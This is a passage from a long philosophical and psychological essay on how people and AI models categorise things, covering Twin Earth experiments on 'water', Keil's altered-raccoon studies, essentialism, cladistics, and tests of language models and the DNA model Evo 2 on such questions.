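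| Liquid on Twin Earth | Water in one sense, but not in another | Water | Not water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not H₂O, but looks and behaves like water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Not H₂O, and doesn't look like water or suit drinking | 15% | 4% | 81% |

Only a quarter gave Putnam's answer. The most popular statement was a long compromise, which some people may have chosen to avoid committing themselves, so in another experiment 182 people rated its two halves separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the substance or animal looked like the real thing, average agreement was 4.73 that in a sense it belonged to the kind and 4.39 that in a sense it truly did not, both only slightly above the midpoint of 4.

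These results are the evidence for the two-standards view, which also seemed to fit chicory coffee. The main rival view is that people use a single criterion that blends superficial and deeper properties. As Tobia and colleagues note, XYZ could then be "sort of water". Participants couldn't choose that answer in either experiment, so the results don't count strongly against blending, but they do count against the idea that people go by deep properties alone. Putnam could accept much of this. If XYZ is not water in at least one sense of the word, Oscar and his double mean different things by "water" in that sense, and steps 3 to 5 still follow.

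### Tea has more H₂O in it than the sea

In four experiments with 159 undergraduates, *Water Is Not H2O* (Malt, 1994) tested whether people's beliefs about H₂O explain which everyday liquids they call "water". According to *Under Pressure from the Empirical Data* (Miller, 2007), one group sorted liquids such as tap water, swamp water, tea, cola, sweat and cleaning fluid into water and non-water, and another group estimated how much H₂O each contained.

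Neither the presence of H₂O nor its proportion accounted well for what people called "water". The students estimated that tea was 91% H₂O and salt water 83%, though salt water presumably counts as water and tea does not. They also thought that tears contained more H₂O than pond water, but were less likely to accept tears as a type of water.

The students' percentages were too low, but they had tea and salt water in the right order. Pietroski, in *Semantic Internalism*, collected real figures, mostly from the US Department of Agriculture, and had the water from a private well analysed:

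| Liquid | H₂O | Ordinarily called "water" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tea | 99.7% | no |
| Diet cola | 99.5% | no |
| Well water | 99.4% | yes |
| Coffee | 99.4% | no |
| Espresso | 97.8% | no |
| Ocean water | 96.5% | yes |
| Light beer (Bud Light) | 95.0% | no |
| Distilled vinegar | 94.8% | no |

No minimum percentage gives the right answers. Any threshold low enough to include the sea also includes tea, coffee, espresso and diet cola.

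Miller reports two defences of the chemical rule by the linguist Barbara Abbott. The first is that people speak loosely and would agree that Sprite is water if pressed to be precise. Miller replies that nobody has shown this, and that assuming it begs the question. Abbott's second defence is that "water" is vague, like most ordinary words. But even a vague minimum percentage of H₂O can't count salt water as water and exclude tea, because tea contains more H₂O than salt water does. A more serious worry about the results is that some of the students may have been going by the names, since "salt water", "swamp water" and "pond water" all contain the word "water".

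The linguist Noam Chomsky avoids the problem of names by keeping the liquid the same. In a 1995 example that Pietroski quotes, someone makes tea by dipping a tea bag into a cup of tap water. Someone else fills a second cup from a tap whose reservoir the waterworks has treated with tea, perhaps as a new kind of purifier. That cup contains water, even if a chemist cannot tell its contents from those of the first. If somebody dips a tea bag into a third cup, which holds pure H₂O, it then contains tea, although it may have a higher proportion of H₂O than most tap water.

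If this is right, chemical make-up is not enough to make something water, because two liquids with the same make-up get different names. The liquids differ in how they came about, as we would expect on the origin account, but they also differ in purpose. Suppose a town put tea into its reservoir so that residents could have tea on tap. The tea would reach the cup by the same route as Chomsky's purified water, yet many people would probably call it tea. Pietroski, summarizing Chomsky's point, mentions both sources and intended purposes, and purpose may well matter more.

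*Many a slip between cup and lip*, a review in Times Higher Education, dismissed the example as a linguistic illusion that depends on a non-standard definition of water. But the chemical rule needs that definition, H₂O with some impurities, since almost nothing that people drink is pure H₂O. The philosopher Segal sets out a more radical conclusion that some draw: if the same liquid both is and is not water, perhaps there is no set of things to which "water" applies, and so nothing for step 2 of Putnam's argument to be true about.

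Pietroski accepts that conclusion about the word but keeps part of Putnam's point. He holds that "water" gives a speaker access to a family of concepts. One is scientific and covers only H₂O, allowing for impurities, while others depend on look and use. To show that a substance's uniformity need not narrow the meaning of its name, Pietroski imagines a planet where all the mud has the same molecular structure. Scientists there could introduce a technical concept of mud, but they could surely still use their ordinary word for the varied mud on Earth. The philosophy paper *Water is not H2O*, which shares its title with Malt's study, likewise identifies a hidden assumption in the slogan, namely that the kind ordinary speakers recognise is also a kind that chemists recognise.

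### What makes two people's concepts of water the same

Sainsbury and Tye defend the historical account in their 2012 book *Seven Puzzles of Thought and How to Solve Them*. They trace each concept to an originating use, in which somebody introduces it without taking it over from anyone else. People whose uses go back to the same originating use share the concept, whatever they go on to believe. Oscar and his double have different concepts because their uses of "water" go back to different originating uses. Concepts introduced independently are different even if they are about the same thing. Ancient astronomers who named the morning star and the evening star separately had two concepts of the planet Venus, which explains how someone could think that the morning star was bright and doubt that the evening star was.

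This view is attractive because it leaves room for error, as with the child who is mistaken about coffee. People once believed that water was a basic element, and on the historical account, the chemists who showed that it was a compound corrected that belief rather than introducing a new concept. The drawback is that a difference in history alone is enough to make two concepts different. If two isolated peoples each coined a word for the stuff in their rivers and believed all the same things about it, they would still have different concepts.

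The main rival view is that a concept's role in inference determines which concept it is. Having the concept of water means inferring that it will quench thirst, freeze if it gets cold enough, and so on. On this view, Oscar and his double share a concept in 1750 because they would draw the same inferences, and the isolated peoples share one too. But no two people draw exactly the same inferences about anything, so if every difference counts, hardly anyone shares a concept with anyone else.

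Marti, Wu and colleagues, in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, give some idea of how rarely people would share a concept. They recruited 1,799 Americans online and gave each one a single target word, either an animal such as *finch* or a politician such as *Abraham Lincoln*. Each person answered 36 questions twice, such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" People repeated their own answers 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time.

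A statistical model then sorted people into clusters according to their answers. It preferred fewer clusters, but added one when this explained the answers sufficiently better, and it allowed for the rate at which people contradict themselves. To estimate how many clusters the sample had missed, the team borrowed a method from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught. In its basic form, the estimate is:

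Ŝ = S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2 f₂)

Here S is the number of clusters found, n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of clusters with one person, and f₂ is the number with two. Suppose 100 people fall into 10 clusters, of which four contain one person and two contain two people. The estimate is 10 + 0.99 × 16 / 4, or about 14. When many clusters contain only one person, a bigger sample would probably turn up more clusters. Marti and colleagues used a refined version that also counts clusters of three and four people.

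They conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants in the population. People could still agree often if most of them had the same variant. If 80% had one variant and ten others had 2% each, two random people would match about 64% of the time. The team therefore also estimated the chance that two random people share a variant, which ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. Over most of the range, people guessed that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, however many actually did. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as whether a finch is smart, found similar numbers of variants.

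These estimates would show that two people who talk about finches usually have different concepts only if similarity judgements are part of what makes a concept the one it is. A defender of the historical account can say that the participants share one concept of a finch but have different beliefs about finches. In Shea's terms, the questions seem to measure the store of information connected to a concept, not the concept itself. Someone who holds the role view could also count only central inferences, such as that a finch is a bird, but would then have to say what makes an inference central. The figures are probably underestimates, because a longer list of questions could separate people further.

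*Cognitive Ontology* (Khalidi, 2023) uses both history and ability to decide whether someone has a concept. History alone seems too lenient a test. A man might learn the word "apple" from other speakers but think apples are brown and starchy and grow underground, and be unable to tell them from potatoes. On a strict historical view he has the concept of an apple, but few people would ordinarily say so. Ability alone seems too strict a test, because psychologists credit children with adult concepts on limited evidence. For example, three-month-old infants look longer at a person who reaches a goal inefficiently than at one who does so efficiently, and researchers conclude from this that infants have concepts of cause, cost and goal.

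Khalidi thinks we are justified in crediting children with adult concepts, because children live in the same world as adults and nearly all of them will grow into competent speakers. Saying that a child has the concept of an animal but doesn't know that animals breathe oxygen is also more informative than inventing a new concept for each stage of childhood. This practice has limits, though. Preschool children seem to use "alive" for a mixture of moving, active and real, and the psychologist Susan Carey credits them with a separate concept. Khalidi offers no formula for weighing history against ability, and accepts that some borderline cases have no correct answer.

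The views compare as follows. The last column is partly a guess, given that there is no formula:

| Two parties | Historical account | Inferential role, strictly applied | Khalidi's mixed view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oscar and his double in 1750 | different concepts | same | probably different |
| Isolated peoples with the same beliefs about H₂O | different | same | probably same |
| A child and a chemist who speak the same language | same | different | same, if the child can do enough |
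| The man who confuses apples with potatoes, and a grocer | same | different | different |

### When a language model writes "water"

A language model learned the word "water" from text written mostly by people. On the historical account, its uses of the word descend from the same origins as everyone else's, so it may have inherited the human concept. A model trained on the writings of Twin Earth would have inherited the Twin Earth concept instead. But the account is about thinkers, so it may not apply to a model. The words on a photocopy also descend from human uses, and nobody thinks the photocopier has a concept of water.

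On the role view, whether a model has the concept of water depends on what it infers. It should conclude that water will put out a wood fire but may spread an oil fire, and that a pipe may burst if the water in it freezes. If people's concepts come in ten to thirty variants, though, there is no single human role for a model to match. A more reasonable test would be to give the model the questions that Marti and colleagues asked and see whether its answers fall into one of the human clusters.

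On Khalidi's view, a text-only model is a borderline case. It has the linguistic half of the right history and may have many of the right abilities, but water has affected it only through what people wrote. Someone who says that it is raining has normally felt rain, and for those who think such contact with the world is essential, the lack of it is enough to rule the model out. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the philosopher Cheryl Chen says that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not".

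The same article discusses another of Putnam's thought experiments, in which an ant crawling across the sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. Most people would say the line only resembles a picture of Churchill, because the ant knows nothing of him. If the ant traced what looked like a sentence about water, it would presumably not be about water either, and a sceptic can say the same of a language model's output.

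Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen answered the sceptic in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). A word refers when it is connected to the thing in the world that it is about. The ant's marks resemble a sentence by accident, whereas a model produces "water" because people used that word to talk about water. Mandelkern and Linzen draw on the philosopher Saul Kripke's view that a name refers to a person through a chain of speakers leading back to that person. Someone who has merely overheard the name of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano can refer to him, even if everything they believe about him is false. If people can refer to something without having encountered it or having true beliefs about it, it seems arbitrary to require either of a model. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the history of the text may be enough for a model's words to refer.

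In a 2024 response, Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy accepted the argument for a narrow class of expressions, such as proper names, but warned against extending it to language in general. "Water" illustrates the difficulty. A chain of speakers can lead back to one man, Peano, but if Chomsky and Pietroski are right, "water" has no single set of things for a chain to lead back to, and what a speaker is talking about depends on the purpose at hand.

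A name can also come to refer to something else as it passes from speaker to speaker. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and that Europeans came to use it for the island through a misunderstanding. Kripke required that a person who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Whether a model can intend anything is disputed. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), argue that advanced models do have beliefs, desires and intentions. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) point out that even a model's new sentences could inherit meaning from human text without any such intention, much as a printed book does, but they find it harder to explain this way how a model could invent a name for something new.

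Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that having a body or senses is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's internal states to be about the world. This seems right at least about reference, since people say a lot about places and centuries they have never encountered. Many current models also take photographs as input, which gives them some contact with water, though not the kind Chen has in mind.

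### Why reference is not enough

If Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's word "water" refers to water, the model may still be unable to tell water from other substances. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other members of his community could tell them apart. A model could inherit the reference of "water" in the same way and yet take swamp water for a different substance, or accept clear vinegar as water. Two models trained on the same text, one tiny and one enormous, would inherit their words from the same history of use, but the tiny one might produce little except nonsense.

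The Twin Earth story shows that sorting things correctly does not determine what a word refers to either. Suppose the two planets had identical writings, and engineers on each planet trained a model on them in the same way. The two models would have identical internals and give identical answers to every question about every liquid. On the historical account, "water" would still refer to H₂O in one model's writing and to XYZ in the other's. No test of the models' answers could reveal this difference, so such tests cannot measure reference in this sense.

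An experiment shows that a model can use words correctly with a poor grasp of what they stand for. The Harvard Gazette reports that Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher, and colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan. The model gave accurate directions 99% of the time. But when the team tried to reconstruct the map that its directions implied, the result had invented roads, jumped across Central Park and ran diagonally through the city's grid. On the historical account, the model's street names could still refer to real streets, because the names in its training data did, even though its routes did not fit together into any possible map of Manhattan.

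## Altered animals and a converted coffeepot: origin against appearance

In a story about surgery, an experimenter can change an animal's look and smell while keeping its parents and birth the same. The altered animal is a variant of its old kind according to the origin account, but a member of a new kind according to an account based on surface similarity.

### Keil's raccoon and coffeepot

In work published in 1989, Frank Keil told children stories about altered animals and objects. In one, doctors shaved off some of a raccoon's fur, dyed the rest black, bleached a white stripe down its back and put a sac of smelly liquid inside its body. The children saw pictures of the animal before and after, and had to say whether it was now a skunk or a raccoon. In another, the doctors sealed the top of a coffeepot, sawed off its handle, spout and base, attached a little stick, cut a window in the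 side and filled the pot with bird food.

Keil scored each answer from 1 (the thing has changed kind) to 3 (it is still what it was), with 2 for a child who wavered. Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, estimated the average scores from Keil's graphs:

| School year (average age) | Animals and other living kinds | Artefacts |
| --- | --- | --- |
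| Kindergarten (5 years 8 months) | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Second grade (7 years 6 months) | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Fourth grade (9 years 9 months) | 2.8 | 1.3 |

If every answer had been a clear 1 or 3, an average score of 2.8 would mean that nine in ten answers were "still a raccoon", and 1.75 would mean that fewer than four in ten were. Artefacts showed no such trend. In JoVE's *categories and inductive inferences*, a video guide to the experiment, a tyre is made into a rubber shoe, and children of five, seven and nine all typically call it a shoe.

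Only the animal stories help decide between the two accounts. Surface similarity predicts a change of kind in both the raccoon and coffeepot stories, so the older children's answers about the raccoon count against it. Their answers about the coffeepot fit surface similarity, but they also fit an account based on use, because the object no longer holds coffee and now feeds birds. They even fit a version of the origin account, because people who rebuild a pot as a bird feeder have made a bird feeder, which gives the object a second origin, whereas no operation can give a raccoon different parents. The psychologists Douglas Medin and Edward Shoben found a similar contrast with a much smaller change. People thought a straightened banana was still a banana but a straightened boomerang was just a stick.

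### A stricter version of the experiment

Keil's interviews were informal, and the interviewers knew what the study was meant to show. They challenged the children's answers and often told the children what kind of parents or babies the animal had. A child who hears the same question again may well conclude that their first answer was wrong.

Asplin therefore repeated the study with a fixed script and an interviewer who did not know the hypotheses. The participants were fifteen seven-year-olds, fifteen ten-year-olds and fifteen adults. After asking what the thing was now, the interviewer asked what kind of babies it would have, or what would grow from its seeds. These are the average scores for familiar animals and plants and for artefacts, on Keil's scale and after any changes of mind:

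| Age | What is it now? | What will its offspring be? | Artefacts: what is it now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven | 1.02 | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| Ten | 1.35 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| Adult | 1.78 | 2.27 | 1.00 |

The gap between animals and artefacts still widened with age, but the scores for animals were far lower than Keil's. Even the adults scored below the midpoint of 2, so on balance they thought the altered animal had become the new kind. Asplin had also removed mentions of changes in the animals' behaviour from Keil's stories, which should have made it easier to say that a raccoon was still a raccoon. Keil's informal interviews seem the most likely reason for his higher scores, either because they steered the children's answers or because they made the children think harder.

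Scores for offspring were higher at every age. Eight of the 45 participants, four of them adults, consistently said that the animal was now the new kind but would have babies of the old kind. Similarly, Keil had found that some kindergartners who decided an animal had changed were troubled to learn that it had babies of the original kind. Asplin treats this combination as an intermediate stage of understanding, but that is hard to believe of the adults, who may have used "skunk" for anything that looks like a skunk while knowing how reproduction works.

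Half of the animals and plants in the study were probably unfamiliar to the participants. One was the hoatzin, a South American bird, which the doctors altered to look like a goose. Participants treated unfamiliar kinds much like familiar ones, and those who said that an altered raccoon would have raccoon babies also said that an altered hoatzin would have hoatzin babies. These participants cannot have remembered this about hoatzins. Asplin, following the psychologist Gary Marcus, concluded that people use a rule with variables: for any x and any species Y, if x belongs to Y, then x has offspring of kind Y.

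### Rips's pizza and the creature that changed

Lance Rips, also writing in 1989, asked whether judgements of similarity and category go together. He had people think of a round object about three inches across, halfway in size between the largest quarter (the American coin) and the smallest pizza they could imagine. *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments* reports that people judged the object more similar to a quarter but categorised it as a pizza.

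Diameter can explain the similarity judgement. A quarter is about one inch across, two inches smaller than the object. A five-inch pizza also differs by two inches, but every larger pizza differs by more. The exemplar formula from the first section, applied to diameter alone, would therefore favour the quarter.

People presumably chose the pizza because pizzas vary in size and quarters don't. Suppose pizzas average 12 inches with a standard deviation of 3, and quarters average 0.955 inches with a standard deviation of 0.01. A three-inch object is 3 standard deviations below the average pizza and about 200 above the average quarter. This calculation uses only observable sizes, so people's choice is evidence against categorizing by raw distance in size, but not against categorizing by appearance in general. But people also know that quarters are all the same size because a mint makes them to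 a standard.

Edward Smith and Steven Sloman reproduced the result only in part. In their 1994 experiments, some people read sparse descriptions that gave little more than an object's diameter, and others read richer ones that added a typical feature of the less variable category, such as a silver colour. Category and similarity judgements differed only when the descriptions were sparse and people had to think aloud. Smith and Sloman concluded that people can categorise by rule or by similarity, and that they tend to use a rule when a description offers little else or when they have to justify an answer.

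However, people may have thought that a quarter has to be silver, just as it has to be the right size, rather than that the colour is merely typical. *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments* describes an attempt to avoid this problem by teaching people new categories of unfamiliar shapes, in which the experimenters decided which features were necessary and which were only typical. People still sorted by the necessary feature, contrary to Smith and Sloman's suggestion.

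Rips's other well-known experiment is closer to Keil's. Toxic waste makes a birdlike creature lose its feathers and grow extra legs and a brittle shell. It then mates with an ordinary member of its species and has birdlike young. People judged the changed creature more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. In a second version, the same change is a normal part of growing up for its species. People judged the creature's young form similar to a bird but were less willing to categorise it as one.

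### Essences, and whether people need them

Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed in 1989 that the explanation is psychological essentialism, the belief in hidden essences mentioned in the first section. In their view, people believe that an animal's essence causes its visible features, but they need not know what the essence is. A child may have only a placeholder, the belief that something makes an animal a raccoon, and may later fill it in with blood, "insides" or DNA. People assume that surgery doesn't change the essence, so they judge that the raccoon is still a raccoon. If a creature naturally grows a shell, they infer that it had the essence of a shelled creature all along. Most people don't think coffeepots have essences, which would explain why they accept that the pot can become a bird feeder.

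The psychologist Susan Gelman has collected much of the evidence for this view in children. In *The Development of Induction within Natural Kind and Artifact Categories* (Gelman, 1988), preschool and school-age children learned facts, such as that an apple has pectin inside, and then said whether the same was true of other apples, a banana and a stereo. Earlier studies had shown that children as young as three and a half base such inferences on category membership. In later work with Henry Wellman, Gelman asked children about a calf that grows up among pigs. Four-year-olds mostly said that it would moo and have a straight tail. They had to predict how the calf would turn out, so they could not answer from its looks.

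People may differ more than this explanation implies. When Hampton and colleagues returned to Rips's stories in 2007, the larger group of participants went by how the creature now looked and behaved, and a smaller group went by what it had been originally. An average rating near the middle of the scale can therefore hide two groups with opposite views, and this may be true of the adults in Asplin's study.

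The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2000 that the evidence does not require any belief in essences. People need only believe that being a raccoon causes an animal to have a ringed tail, without any opinion about what inside the animal causes it. Someone who believes this will normally treat a striped back and a bad smell as signs of a skunk. But if surgeons put the stripe there, the surgery explains it, and the stripe is no longer a sign that the animal is a skunk. This accounts for Keil's results with fewer assumptions. However, Medin and Ortony's placeholder specifies so little that an experiment could hardly distinguish it from Strevens's proposal. Both views predict the same answers about raccoons, and neither explains why some adults said "skunk".

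David Rose and Shaun Nichols accept that people believe in essences but think the essence is a purpose. Their participants said bees are for making honey and spiders for spinning webs. In one story, scientists remove a bee's wings and antennae, give it two more legs and insert something for making webs. People call the creature a bee if it still makes honey afterwards and a spider if it spins webs instead. The origin account predicts that they would call it a bee in both cases.

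Critics replied that a creature's purpose matters only as a clue to its insides, since a bee that spins webs has presumably changed internally too. The story also does not separate purpose from behaviour, because making honey is both. To address this second problem, Rose, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Teleology and generics*, had one group of people sort properties into behavioural, biological, social and purpose-related ones. Other participants then categorised creatures that had lost one of these properties, and changes of purpose affected their judgements most. This is reasonable evidence that purpose matters for animals as well as tools, though it does not rule out that people infer different insides from a different purpose.

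### How an object was made

Use alone cannot determine what kind of thing an artefact is. A broken coffeepot is still a coffeepot, and a coffeepot that holds flowers is not usually called a vase. The psychologist Paul Bloom proposed in 1996 that a thing is a chair if somebody intended to make a chair and succeeded. On this view, its look and use matter mainly as evidence of what the maker intended.

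Gelman and Bloom tested the idea in 2000 with three-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults. They described objects that had been made either on purpose or by accident, such as a newspaper that ended up in the shape of a hat. People tended to call it a hat if somebody had folded it carefully and a newspaper if it had taken that shape by accident, though it looked the same in both cases. Even the three-year-olds took account of how the object was made.

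Bloom's proposal also gives the right answer about Keil's coffeepot, because the doctors intended to turn it into a bird feeder and succeeded. Origin and appearance may therefore conflict less for artefacts than the coffeepot story suggests. A better test would be a coffeepot that a falling tree crushes into something birds happen to feed from. It might count as a bird feeder by similarity and present use, but on Bloom's account it is a ruined coffeepot.

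### The same choice in biology

Biologists have also had to choose between resemblance and origin. In the 1960s Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath wanted to make classification objective by scoring organisms on as many traits as possible and grouping them by overall similarity. The German entomologist Willi Hennig had argued since 1950 for grouping strictly by descent. Under his rule, a proper group consists of an ancestor and all its descendants, which biologists now call a clade.

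A lizard, a crocodile and a bird illustrate the difference. Here are seven characters, chosen to keep the example short:

| Character | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scales over most of the body | yes | yes | no |
| Cold-blooded | yes | yes | no |
| Walks on four legs | yes | yes | no |
| Teeth | yes | yes | no |
| Long bony tail | yes | yes | no |
| Heart with four chambers | no | yes | yes |
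| Opening in the side of the lower jaw | no | yes | yes |

The crocodile matches the lizard on five characters and the bird on two. Grouping by overall similarity therefore puts the crocodile with the lizard, as the traditional class of reptiles did.

To group animals by descent, a biologist has to ask which features are new. Fossils and more distant relatives indicate that the common ancestor of all three animals had the first five characters and lacked the last two. The lizard and the crocodile both kept scales and teeth from that ancestor, but this is no evidence that they are especially close, because the bird's ancestors had them too and lost them. The four-chambered heart and the opening in the jaw are evidence that the crocodile and the bird are more closely related, since the simplest explanation is that both inherited them from an ancestor the lizard does not share.

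We can check this by counting changes. If the crocodile and the bird are the closest relatives, the five old characters each changed once, on the way to birds, and the two new ones each arose once, in the ancestor that crocodiles and birds share, for a total of seven changes. If the lizard and the crocodile are the closest relatives, the five old characters still changed once each, but each new one must have either arisen twice or arisen once and then disappeared in lizards, for a total of nine. Seven characters alone would be weak evidence, and four-chambered hearts did arise separately in mammals. But DNA and many other features of the skeleton also support the view that a crocodile is more closely related to a sparrow than to a lizard.

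Most biologists now follow Hennig in classifying by ancestry, so they count birds among the reptiles or avoid the word "reptile". Keil's fourth-graders gave the answer biologists would give, but perhaps for a reason most biologists would reject, since biologists don't think a species needs an essence. Raccoons vary in their genes as they do in their fur, and a raccoon with an unusual mutation is still a raccoon because of its ancestry.

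### May we call dolphins fish?

Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, have argued for years over whether it is a mistake to call a dolphin a fish. One side says it isn't, because a boundary between categories cannot be true or false. On this view, ancient sailors wanted a word for the finned things that swam in the sea, which include dolphins, and modern biologists draw the line elsewhere because they have other interests.

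The other side replies that a category is useful only if knowing that something belongs to it lets people predict features they have not yet observed. The sailors' category supports some predictions, because dolphins and fish separately evolved fins and streamlined bodies. But someone who classes dolphins as fish, and knows that about 97% of fish species lay eggs, will wrongly predict that dolphins lay eggs. On this view, our purposes determine which features we care about but not which features occur together.

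A person can call dolphins fish without expecting them to lay eggs, by remembering that these particular fish bear live young, breathe air and produce milk. But that person has stored the features of mammals under another heading, and relies mostly on that heading to predict anything about dolphins. Both sides can therefore agree about every feature of dolphins, and their argument is mainly about words. A commenter on the forum reasonably suggested asking whether the creature needs air instead of whether it is a fish.

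Descent does not support the usual boundary between fish and dolphins. Salmon are more closely related to dolphins than to sharks, because salmon and dolphins both descend from early bony fish and sharks do not. Any clade that contains salmon and sharks therefore also contains dolphins, along with people. If "fish" named a clade, dolphins would be fish. The everyday concept rests partly on appearance and way of life. It excludes dolphins because they descend from land mammals, even though land mammals descend from fish.

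### Language models on Keil's and Rips's questions

Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, put some of these questions to two of OpenAI's models of the time, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each question once, adding a request to explain the answer carefully:

| Question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raccoon altered to look like a skunk | raccoon | both |
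| Coffeepot rebuilt as a bird feeder | bird feeder | bird feeder |
| Three-inch round object: pizza or quarter? | quarter | quarter |

GPT-4 explained that the raccoon's "genetic makeup and species" had not changed. GPT-3.5 also mentioned genetics, but gave looks equal weight and concluded that the animal was "both a skunk and a raccoon". That is not a bad answer, given how Asplin's adults responded. On the three-inch object, both models differed from most of Rips's participants. GPT-4 noted that even personal pizzas are usually at least six inches across, and suggested that the object might be an oversized novelty quarter. That is possible, but the answer doesn't account for how little real quarters vary in size.

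These answers are now dated, and they were weak evidence even in 2023. The questions come from well-known publications, and Han and colleagues warn that some form of them was probably in the training data. A model trained on text about Keil's raccoon can give the accepted answer without having learned any general principle about altered animals.

The main experiments in the same paper used new questions to test how people and models extend an unnamed property from one category to another, such as from robins to sparrows or to geese. GPT-4 showed most of the same patterns as people. In a few separate examples, though, it relied on general similarity even when something else was more relevant to the property. One such property was usually gathering large amounts of food at once. People find it more likely that hawks do this if tigers do than if chickens do, presumably because hawks and tigers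 both hunt. GPT-4 chose the chickens, because they are birds. Being related matters much more for the structure of a liver than for feeding habits, and the model did not seem to make this distinction.

In *You are what you're for*, Zhang, She and colleagues tested older models more systematically. They first gave published stories to a small version of GPT-3 and to BLOOM, an open multilingual model, 50 times each. GPT-3 agreed with the majority of people 91% of the time on Hampton's stories, in which the creature ends up looking and acting like another animal, but only 49% on Keil's. BLOOM scored 68% and 42%. A model that judged the animal by its latest description would do well on Hampton's stories and badly on Keil's raccoon.

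They then wrote new stories, which the models could not have memorised. In one, scientists try to turn a chicken into a worm. Afterwards it still looks like a chicken, but it no longer produces eggs and only helps to decompose organic matter. They varied appearance and purpose separately for four living things, four natural non-living things (such as clouds) and four artefacts. With a larger version of GPT-3, changing the purpose raised the probability of the answer "new thing" by about 80 percentage points, while changing the appearance raised it by 11. In a second experiment, changing what the thing was made of had an effect of 46 points, compared with 26 for appearance. When the stories varied all three, purpose had the largest effect, although for natural non-living things its effect was barely larger than that of material. BLOOM's answers showed much weaker effects and were often unclear.

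Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that language alone can transmit a belief in essences. The results show that GPT-3 did not simply go by described looks, but they also count against the idea that it followed origin. Every story begins with an ordinary chicken or worm, and that beginning had little influence on its answers. An effect of 80 points is possible only if the model usually answered "new thing" when the purpose had changed.

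Word association could also explain GPT-3's choices, and more simply. The purposes came from GPT-3 itself, which had named egg production when the team asked what a chicken is for. A phrase such as "decompose organic matter" often occurs near "worm" in text, so a model could choose "worm" without any belief about what makes something a worm. The team considered this kind of explanation and rejected it because transformation stories are the classic test of essentialism. But they are a good test for people because we have other reasons to think that people understand the stories, and it was much less clear that GPT-3 did.

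Current models are far more capable, and a better test for them would use invented species, whose names are not already associated with a purpose or habit. Suppose a *dorrel* has blue scales and lives in burrows, and a *fimmet* has grey fur and lives in trees. Surgeons give a dorrel grey fur and train it to live in trees. The experimenter could ask what the animal is, what its young will look like and whether a disease that affects only dorrels could infect it. Half of the stories should replace the surgery with normal growth, as Rips did, because a model that has only learned to choose the animal's first name will then answer wrongly. People should answer the same questions, since many adults may well call the altered animal a fimmet and still expect it to have scaly young.

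### Evolutionary relationships inside Evo 2

In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners released Evo 2, a model of DNA rather than language. They trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA from across the living world to predict each letter from those before it. Later that year Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, reported that Evo 2 internally represents how bacterial species are related. The team recorded the model's internal activity on DNA from many species and used it to place each species as a point in a space. The points lay roughly on a curved surface, and the distance between two species along that surface corresponded fairly well to their distance on the evolutionary tree.

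The model seems to group organisms by descent, but a model that represented only sequence similarity would produce much the same map, because in ordinary genomes related species mostly have similar DNA. The animal experiments could separate descent from resemblance because surgery changed an animal's appearance without changing its descent.

They do come apart when lineages evolve at different speeds. In the simplest standard model of DNA change, every letter is equally likely to turn into any of the other three. The expected fraction p of positions at which two species differ is then:

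p = ¾ × (1 − exp(−4d/3))

Here d is the average number of changes per position along the two branches that separate the species. It can exceed p because some positions change more than once. Suppose species A and B are each other's closest relatives and C is more distantly related, but B has evolved very quickly. Let d be 0.55 between A and B, and 0.2 between A and C. The formula gives a difference of about 39% between A and B and 18% between A and C. Grouping by resemblance would therefore put A with C, even though A is more closely related to B, just as the crocodile resembles the lizard but is more closely related to the bird.

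Distance on an evolutionary tree usually means branch length, which is d or something like it. In this example, A is also nearer to C than to B by branch length, although B is its closest relative. So a perfect match between Evo 2's internal distances and branch lengths would show that the model represents how much change separates two species, but not that it represents who descends from whom. That amount of change would include some allowance for repeated changes at the same position, which a count of differences between sequences leaves out.

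Sequence similarity is therefore enough to explain the published correspondence. Comparing Evo 2 with a much simpler method would help. Bacterial species differ in how often they use each short string of DNA letters, and these strings can be counted without a neural network. If distances between the counts matched the tree as well as Evo 2's distances do, there would be little reason to credit the model with anything more. Cases like that of A, B and C would be even more informative, because the order of branching and the amount of change favour different groupings.

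An experimenter could also alter a gene's appearance, as Keil's doctors altered the raccoon's. DNA can spell most amino acids in several ways, and species differ in which spellings they use most. The experimenter could take a gene from one bacterium and respell it in the style of a distant species without changing the protein it codes for. If Evo 2 then placed the gene with the distant species, it would be using spelling. If it kept the gene near its source, it would be using something the respelling left intact, such as the protein, which would still be a kind of resemblance, though a deeper one than spelling.

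Bacteria complicate matters further because they pass genes to one another directly, even between distant species. A recently transferred gene therefore has a different history from the bacterium that carries it. An experimenter testing whether Evo 2 tracks descent would first have to decide which history the model should track.

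## Shape: what stays the same when a figure is moved, turned or resized

A raccoon has parents and coffee comes from a plant, but a triangle needs no particular origin. It can be drawn with a pencil, cut out with scissors or formed by three stars, so the origin account explains little about shape. The invariance account is strongest here, because mathematicians have defined exactly what it means for a figure to stay the same under a set of changes.

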